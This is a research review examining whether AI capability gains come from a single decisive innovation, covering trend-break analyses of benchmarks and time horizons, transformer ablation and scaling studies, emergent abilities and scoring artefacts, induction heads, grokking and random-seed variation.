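*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested for a break in the trend using four measures: Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

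On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep, so there was both a jump and faster progress afterward, as in the superconductor record. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed neither. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI had just a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a break would have been easy to miss.

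*WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a rough idea of the size of the jump. It estimates horizons for the same problems and finds that they double every 4.8 months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 1.9 hours in June 2024, and o1-preview had one of 6.2 hours less than three months later. At the usual rate, that increase would have taken about eight months, so it came about five months early. The trend then caught up, because later models improved more slowly. By June 2025, o3-pro had reached 11.8 hours, but doubling every 4.8 months from o1-preview's level would have given about 23.

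Step-by-step reasoning resembles the ingredient that the secret sauce argument describes, in that existing models had a lot of unused ability. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, note that the gains came largely without bigger training runs, and infer that developers probably have more clever techniques to find. But users had known of a weaker version since 2022, when they found that asking a language model to work step by step often improved its answers. The clearest gains were also in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Several things changed at about the same time, including how much computing power models used to answer each question, so we can't attribute all the gains to one idea.

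### Did any model in 2026 break the trend?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview looked as if it might be a sudden jump in capability. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, at the noisy upper edge of what METR could then measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models replaces the jump with a steeper trend line.

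In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Companies release models in batches and hold some back, so the public can see one sudden jump where the developer saw several ordinary steps. Outsiders could also miss a real jump at first, because a company that found a decisive ingredient might not announce it.

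Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a research breakthrough might explain why the acceleration started, but not why it lasted. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that figure, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. If METR is right, the acceleration supports the view that AI will speed up its own development, but is very weak evidence that AI lacks one last ingredient.

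OpenAI's progress looks quite different if we measure only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes figures the company published on how well its models predict unseen text. The results barely changed from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. During the years when they barely changed, time horizons grew faster than ever because OpenAI was getting its gains from later stages of training and from reasoning. One critic suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

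Measured progress can depend as much on the choice of success rate as on the choice of test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that AI capability has no unit that means the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If he is right, "jump" and "steeper slope" describe the chosen measure at least as much as they describe AI. A secret sauce should still be visible, because it would raise many different measures at once, whatever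 their units.

### What a smooth trend leaves open

Even if AI had progressed perfectly smoothly since modern deep learning began about fifteen years ago, that would be weak evidence against an undiscovered ingredient. If researchers had an 18 per cent chance of finding it in any given year, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of going fifteen years without finding it. If the yearly chance were 5 per cent, the chance of not finding it in that time would be about 46 per cent.

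A smooth trend can also hide important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining measure stayed flat for almost three years while reasoning took over as the source of progress. Someone watching a combined index would have seen a fairly steady rise and might have concluded that no new idea was needed. Doubters have a reason to expect the next idea to arrive like the last one, weak at first and with uneven benefits, but past progress doesn't guarantee that every future idea will.

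An ingredient that made AI general should raise its weak skills along with its strong ones, and that had not happened by November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the length of real research tasks that AI can do reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

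## Experiments that measure how much each AI innovation contributed

Trend lines mix every improvement together, so they can't show whether AI progress came from a few ideas or from hundreds. Researchers can get closer to an answer by putting an old component back into a modern model, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it performs.

### Measuring an idea in computing power

Researchers usually express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computing needed to reach the same result. If an old method needs 300 units of computing to reach a certain score and a new one needs 100, the gain is 3. Gains from different methods are supposed to multiply, so researchers use logarithms to calculate each method's share of the total gain. A method with a gain of 10 contributes half of a total gain of 100, because 10 times 10 is 100.

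The result in question is often a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate by fitting an equation that relates loss to model size, amount of training data and year, using about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which they extrapolated to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over nine years. They estimated that the transformer cut the computing needed about 7-fold, with a plausible range of 3 to 46. That is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, or about a fifth of the nine-year total.

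Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed a 22,000-fold gain in their data, and that some innovations might help only large models. Parker Whitfill raised another problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The equation seems to estimate a much smaller benefit from extra data than controlled experiments do, so it may overestimate the benefit from algorithms. Whitfill's rough correction makes the estimated progress nine times slower, with a halving every six years instead of every eight months. More data of the same kind may not resolve the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reported a very wide range of estimates, and had too few suitable models to test whether gains depend on scale.

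### Taking a transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and replaced one component at a time with an older one.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
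| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula | The standard formula | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these looks like a secret sauce. The experiments accounted for a total gain of less than tenfold, and published estimates for innovations the team did not test contributed another factor of less than 10. That left a factor of at least 220 unexplained, more than half of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

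The gains also did not multiply when combined. The team built a "retro" transformer by returning four components to older forms. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern version 3.55 times as efficient, but the fitted curves show it to be only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that old parts work better with one another than with new ones. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 instead of 1.33.

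These designs performed worse when one part was wrong, as someone who believes in a missing ingredient would expect of a well-matched design. But the loss was less than a factor of two, and the designs still worked.

### How a small test can hide a large gain

The team then trained families of models at different sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the team compared them with similarly small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

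For each family, the results fit a simple formula:

excess loss = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and excess loss is the loss above 1.9, the estimated minimum for any model, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The constant *A* and the scaling exponent *α* depend on the model's design. A larger exponent means the model benefits more from extra computing. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

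The difference between 0.093 and 0.067 looks minor. With a hundred times as much computing, the transformer's excess loss falls by 35 per cent and the LSTM's by 27 per cent. But an LSTM can make up the difference only with more computing, and computing buys improvement very slowly. The fitted formulas give these results:

| Operations used to train the transformer | Times as many an LSTM needs for the same loss |
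|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 220 |
| 10^21 | 1,300 |
| 10^23 | 7,900 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing multiplies the transformer's advantage by about six. Someone who tested only at the scale of the top row would think the transformer was a good improvement, with a benefit a few times that of a better rule for adjusting parameters. The retro transformer's line runs nearly parallel to the modern one's, so the benefit from the components that changed after 2017 doesn't grow in this way.

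One other change became much more valuable with scale, though it added no new component. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra computing for larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that training data should grow as fast as model size, a rule now named after the team's Chinchilla model. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction increases training efficiency about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations and about 7-fold at 10^23.

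This may be the closest thing to a missing gear in the history of language models, since developers only had to change the ratio of two quantities, but it caused no leap. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and researchers found it fairly soon after that.

Gundlach and colleagues originally estimated a total gain of 21,400-fold over LSTMs for a model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations. That amount of computing was about on trend for notable AI models in 2025, though the very largest used far more. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about 70 per cent of the gain and the two together for about 90 per cent.

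The shares are more reliable than the total. The team first estimated 6,930-fold progress up to 2023 and later revised this to 3,360-fold. If the true difference between the exponents is a quarter larger or smaller than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the two big changes still account for most of it.

The models in the experiments were also extremely weak. Many comparisons use a loss of 5.3, which means the model is about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. He still finds it persuasive enough to call most earlier estimates misleading, including his own. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well,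 but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

### Was the transformer a secret sauce?

On these figures, algorithmic progress was much lumpier than Genewein and colleagues suggested when they credited most of it to many small changes. The figures also weaken an argument from smooth trends, because a single innovation can produce a steady curve. Suppose researchers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and made no further algorithmic improvements. Computing for the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year, or a hundredfold roughly every three years, and the transformer's lead over the LSTM would have grown sixfold with each hundredfold increase. Algorithms would then seem to improve every year when measured against LSTMs, even though they had not improved at all since the first transformer.

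The timing of the transformer's gains gives less support to the secret sauce argument. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the transformer's extrapolated gain at about 91-fold for the amount of computing used in 2017. That equals a little over four years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, which is a big step but less than half the size of the smallest jump AI Impacts counted. The rest of the gain came over the following years, as developers paid for larger training runs. The first transformer did not suddenly become general either, and its inventors built it mainly to translate between languages.

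The transformer's central idea, self-attention, had also appeared earlier in weaker forms. Self-attention lets a network weigh every part of a text against every other part when it interprets a word. Translation networks used a related kind of attention by 2014, and several papers used self-attention itself before the transformer paper appeared in June 2017. That paper showed that a network could rely on attention instead of the LSTM's running summary. This fits Christiano's expectation that an important idea will first appear in a form that works less well.

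Self-attention may not have been essential. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM without self-attention. The team trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, far larger than the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. At every amount of computing tested, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer. However, the xLSTM's developers ran the comparison, and they used a 2023 transformer design that lacked some later improvements. Still, if two quite different mechanisms scale this well, neither can be the one ingredient that everything depends on, though they might share a deeper one that nobody has isolated.

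The strongest reply for believers is that an idea's effect depends on when people find it. The transformer's benefits arrived gradually partly because researchers found it while training runs were still small. According to the fitted formulas, a field that had kept using LSTMs until training runs reached 10^23 operations would have gained almost 8,000-fold by switching. An undiscovered method with a better exponent could offer a similar jump now, and the gain would grow as data centres get larger.

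Forethought, a research organisation, gives a reason to doubt that such an idea would stay hidden for long. The idea's advantage grows with computing power, until even a badly built version is obviously better than the old method. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, a clumsy version built that year might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but people would still notice. This seems right for ideas that someone tries at large scale. But large runs are expensive, so developers try most ideas on small models first, and they could discard a method whose advantage appears only at larger scale.

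### Data and post-training

The ablations held the training text fixed, so they could not measure how much better data helped. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* varied both the text and the recipe for building the model, using one public example of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The researchers trained models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

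Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave only about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two. Even the 2019 recipe, for GPT-2, used a transformer, so these results don't contradict the transformer's importance. They do suggest that much of the later progress came from collecting and filtering text, which takes patient work and involves no single decisive idea. The balance could be different in large models. They have more capacity to absorb mediocre text, so careful filtering may help them less, and some recipe improvements mainly keep very large training runs from failing.

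Byrnes gives a similar breakdown for one model, GPT-2. Training it cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a recent program called nanochat reaches the same performance for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better data 8-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold and more efficient use of the hardware 2.5-fold.

He thinks improvements to the core algorithm have added perhaps 10-fold since the transformer, apart from the Chinchilla correction. If so, researchers quickly got close to the limit of their basic approach, and a future paradigm might also need little refinement to go from its first success to its full power. This would support his forecast of a sudden takeoff, though he calls the analogy weak evidence. One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, when recent models use dozens more. A co-author replied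 that they had set out to explain progress only up to 2023.

Forethought thinks the study may even understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, with a fixed gain of about 2x. Forethought cites one estimate of 7x at 10^22 operations and another of 20x at 10^20, with the gain rising with scale in both. If these estimates are right, mixture-of-experts would be another innovation that seems modest but gives a large gain at the frontier.

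Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the phrase differently, to mean a company's private know-how. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad multiple-choice test. Some companies got up to 61 times as much from their computing as small developers did. But at the frontier, where computing had grown nearly 5,000-fold, it explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, so no company in that period stayed ahead mainly because of a secret method. The study doesn't show that ideas mattered little, because nearly all the models were transformers and comparing them can't reveal what the transformer contributed.

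The biggest gap in this research is post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, though these models also cost more per use. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is that the computing needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

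Scale-dependent designs can't explain all of that, because capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason. Post-training may also depend on scale, because reinforcement learning teaches little to a model that almost never succeeds. Forethought therefore expects the benefit to rise with scale but finds no conclusive measurement of it.

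### When more computing is not enough

A compute-equivalent gain compares two methods that can both reach the same result. If the old method stops improving before it gets there, no amount of computing will be enough, and the gain is infinite or undefined. Gundlach and colleagues mention this case and avoid it by choosing a loss that every version can reach. This is a sensible way to measure efficiency, but it would not measure the effect of a secret sauce that made new kinds of task possible.

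Training can also become much more efficient without widening the range of tasks a model can do. If a new method cuts the compute needed to train a text predictor a thousandfold, the developer can use it to train the same model as before, which will do nothing new. Training a model to follow instructions can also make it useful for many more tasks while hardly changing how efficiently it learned to predict text.

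To test the argument properly, researchers would have to remove one ingredient from a capable model, give the weakened version much more computing power, and see which unrelated tasks it still could not learn. The models from which Gundlach and colleagues removed components are far too small for this, since they could barely predict a sentence even when intact.

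## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly during training or with scale

Researchers can look for a missing ingredient without examining a model's internals. They test models of several sizes, or copies of one model saved during training, and check whether a skill is absent from one and present in the next. If general intelligence has a threshold, many unrelated skills should appear together.

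### What small models seemed to lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including one from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. DeepMind's Gopher models did no better than guessing until the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 per cent above chance.

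Of the examples, results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects including mathematics, history and law, look most like a generality threshold. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Other abilities appeared after very different amounts of training. Models could add eight-digit numbers, if they wrote out their working, after about 10^20 training operations. They could tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences only after about 2.5 × 10^24, nearly 30,000 times as many. Several abilities appeared at around 3 × 10^23 operations, but that was the amount used to train the largest GPT-3 model. The next-largest used less than a tenth as much computing, so a gradual rise between the two would have looked like a jump.

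The word-meaning test also shows how easily people can conclude from a failure that an idea is missing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might explain the failure, and that a model able to read text in both directions might do better. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring counts the answer only if all five digits are right, so the five probabilities multiply, as they do for a task with several steps.

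| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The last column falls steadily as accuracy on each digit improves, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the rise look even more sudden. The model in the top row gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would usually score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

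Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether sudden jumps in arithmetic ability come from how the ability is measured. They had four GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they kept exact-match scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

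They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of the abilities that people had labelled emergent there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple-choice scoring can also make a small improvement look like a jump. With two options, a model goes from no marks to full marks when the probability it puts on the right one rises from 49 to 51 per cent. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared error in the probability, would barely change, from 0.26 to 0.24. Google's LaMDA models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly under multiple-choice scoring, but not under the Brier score. The team also produced false jumps in image networks by scoring them harshly.

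Partial credit has problems of its own. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. Counting wrong digits would rate the answers 9725 and 2724 as equally good, although one is off by 1 and the other by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that partial credit on a word-unscrambling test correlated poorly with solving the puzzle.

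*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objected to the Brier score because it can improve when a model only redistributes probability among the wrong options. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 paper found that some abilities still appeared once a model's loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous scoring.

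The scoring critique undermines much of the 2022 evidence for sudden changes inside models. It is weaker evidence against sudden changes in what people can use a model for, because a sum with even one wrong digit is of little use to a bank. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, drew a much bolder conclusion in its account of the work, under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That conclusion would follow only if forecasters knew which smoothly improving measure to watch and how usefulness depended on it. The experiments also compared larger and smaller versions of similar designs, so they can't show what effect a new idea would have.

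### Induction heads

Some jumps do not come from scoring. The best-known involves induction heads, which let a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the text. An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. Suppose a story has mentioned Mrs Dursley and the word "Mrs" now appears again. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism works like this:

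1. A head in an early layer adds to each word's internal record a note of the word before it. The record for "Dursley" now includes the fact that "Mrs" came first.
2. At the new "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for records that include "Mrs" as the previous word. It finds "Dursley".
3. The later head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The searching head can't find anything until the copying head works. Together, the two heads can then continue almost any repeated sequence, including sequences of random tokens that never appeared in training.

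*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how well the model learns from what it has just read. Early in training, a model typically gave the right token less than about 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, a difference of under 0.15 nats (a logarithmic unit). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the ratio rose to about 1.5, or 0.4 nats. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the model's overall loss curve showed its only bump.

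Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the gain in learning from context. One-layer transformers never developed these heads, which require two attention heads in sequence, and never learned much from context. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that each head could mix in information about the previous token, one-layer models made the same gain as deeper ones, and deeper models made it earlier. When the team disabled induction heads in small models built only from attention layers, almost all of the learning from context disappeared. For large models the evidence was only a correlation, and the team acknowledged that something else, such as learning to combine layers, could have caused both the formation of induction heads and the gain.

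This transition resembles a secret sauce more than any other in these experiments. Two parts, one of which was useless without the other, combined, and the model improved on every kind of text. Some of the heads also matched patterns that were only loosely similar, which is closer to analogy than to copying.

But the gain was about the same size in small and large models, so it does not explain why the large ones ended up far more capable. In large models the transition came within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training, before they developed most of the skills that people value. It also made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models gave a lower probability to the first "Mrs Potter" after the transition, because they gave a higher one to another "Dursley".

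Later work has narrowed the 2022 hypothesis that induction heads account for most learning from context. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites research by Yin and Steinhardt, who attribute learning a new task from a few examples, the kind of learning that made GPT-3 famous, to a different set of heads.

### What builds up before a network groks

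Sometimes a network memorises its training examples and, long after it seems to have finished learning, picks up the general rule behind them. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of a one-layer transformer that had learned in this way to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 made 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

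The network soon got every training example right but did badly on pairs of numbers it had not seen. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. It had learned to represent each number as an angle, add numbers by turning around a circle, and use trigonometry to read off the answer. It did this at five frequencies, or speeds of turning, and combined the results.

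Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they looked for traces of it in earlier copies of the network. They deleted the five frequencies from each copy's output and measured how much worse it performed.

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Performance on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the examples and doesn't yet use the five frequencies | Poor |
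| 1,400 to 9,400 | It relies more and more on the five frequencies | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It sheds the memorised answers | Improves suddenly |

The general method was therefore in place before the scores improved. The last stage depended on weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's internal numbers. Memorising needed larger numbers than the general method, so the rule gradually removed the memorised answers. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as a competition between the two solutions. That explanation correctly predicted that a network could "ungrok" and go back to memorising.

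A similar build-up can happen without memorising. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks that saw their training data only once gradually developed useful internal features, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

This gives some support to Christiano's view, because the mechanism did not form all at once. But someone who watched only the scores on unseen pairs would have seen hardly any progress for about 8,000 passes, then complete success. Nanda and colleagues could measure the hidden progress only because they had already studied the finished network, and they said they could not predict when the change would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers still typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network.

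### Same size, different result

Researchers usually train only one large model of each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small transformers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not, with few in between.

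An invented example shows how such a split can look like a threshold. Suppose successful runs score 80 and failed ones score 0, and the share of successful runs at four increasing model sizes is 10, 40, 60 and 90 per cent. The average score rises fairly steadily, from 8 to 32 to 48 to 72, but the most common score is 0 at the two smaller sizes and 80 at the two larger ones. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably report a sudden new ability at the third size.

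Schaeffer and colleagues had expected continuous scoring to remove most jumps, but Zhao and colleagues still found two separate groups of runs when they measured loss, which is a continuous score. Wei and colleagues had looked for the model size at which an ability appears, but no single size separated success from failure on these tasks. No model with fewer than three layers managed the longer sums, and most runs just above that minimum still failed.

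The same team's work on MMLU casts doubt on the most general-looking example from 2022. They reset the last part of each network in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, and retrained the models on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some of the 80 copies of the smaller model scored near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give. The copies near zero had failed to produce a valid multiple-choice answer. Zhao and colleagues think that learning to answer in this format causes the sudden gains on MMLU.

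If so, learning one small skill raised scores in 57 subjects because the knowledge was already in the model. That's an overhang, the pattern that believers in a missing ingredient describe. But the skill was how to take a test. Learning it allowed the test to measure the model's existing knowledge of subjects like law and history, without adding to that knowledge.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test of a missing part. The researchers studied Pythia, a family of public language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. Skills such as completing a repeated sequence appeared at unpredictable times, usually earlier in larger models, and some of the smallest models never learned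 them. A skill often appeared between two saved copies only 1,000 steps apart, in a run of 143,000 steps.

The researchers then took the attention patterns from a copy that had just gained a skill and imposed them on the copy before it. Changing up to 16 attention heads brought out most of the skill. The earlier copy had nearly everything it needed and still failed, as the "secret sauce" argument requires. However, the missing part was several heads working together, and the researchers had to identify a separate set for each task.

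Chance matters more in practice than in these averages, because a company trains very few models at the largest scale. One company's model could gain an ability that a rival's model of the same size, trained with the same method, lacks. That advantage would probably be brief, since nearly all of the somewhat larger models in the experiments succeeded.

### Can anyone see a transition coming?

Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities partly by their unpredictability, but since 2025 researchers have predicted one transition, the formation of induction heads, quite well. Aoyama and colleagues found that its timing depends largely on the length of each training passage and the number of passages the model reads before each adjustment to its parameters. Doubling the length reduces the number of adjustments needed for the heads to form by about 35 per cent, and doubling the number of passages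 reduces it by about 23 per cent. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

A formula like this may not hold in other settings. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that in a stripped-down task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the passage length. Longer passages therefore delay induction heads in that task, but in ordinary text the heads form after fewer adjustments when passages are longer. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that longer passages help in ordinary text because the model sees more tokens before each adjustment.

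The formula also gives the same answer for every seed, whereas Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted individual runs by watching for the copying head, which the searching head depends on. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, the copying head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the run. The overall loss gave a median warning of only 50 steps, and slight early improvements in the skill itself did not predict when the full change would come. A forecasting rule that Howe fixed in advance then worked for 19 of 20 new runs, ten with a different model and ten with a different artificial language.

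A transition that looks unpredictable from outside can be predictable to someone who knows its parts. This is less helpful for a secret sauce, because nobody knows its parts. Howe's failures show how much that knowledge matters. In an artificial language where the copying head was useful for another purpose, the head formed in all ten runs in which induction could not develop, and the simple rule raised a false alarm every time. Howe fixed this by combining two signals. In separate grokking experiments, a warning method that needed no labelled examples seemed to work far in advance, but it failed when Howe retested it on new runs.

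### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

If networks gain skills suddenly, we need to explain why their overall loss falls smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth curve averages over many small jumps, as the network learns separate skills they called quanta. In their demonstration, a network learned 500 puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. For each puzzle, it had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s had an odd or even sum. The network learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while its total loss fell smoothly.

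Suppose the *k*-th most common skill is needed with probability proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*α*). Once a network has learned the *n* most common skills, its remaining avoidable loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*α*. In the puzzle experiment *α* was 0.4, so halving that loss took about 5.7 times as many skills. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for most of the Pythia models. If the theory described those models exactly, halving their avoidable loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

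The theory only partly fits real language. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens that models learned to predict suddenly at a certain model size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent, when some clearly build on others.

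*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) provides more direct evidence of hidden jumps. Its method splits a model's loss by individual example and by direction of change in the model's parameters. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, this method identified the skill of carrying a digit, which the loss on each example alone did not reveal. It also found similar breakthroughs in a model of English. In an earlier study of grammar, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), performance on phrases changed sharply while the overall loss looked gradual.

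Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging can hide sudden learning. They trained a network on 64 puzzles like Michaud's. The network learned them at different times, and the fall in its average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the fall in its loss on a typical puzzle. They also revised the theory to let skills depend on one another. In the revised theory, the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by the share of examples that need the skill.

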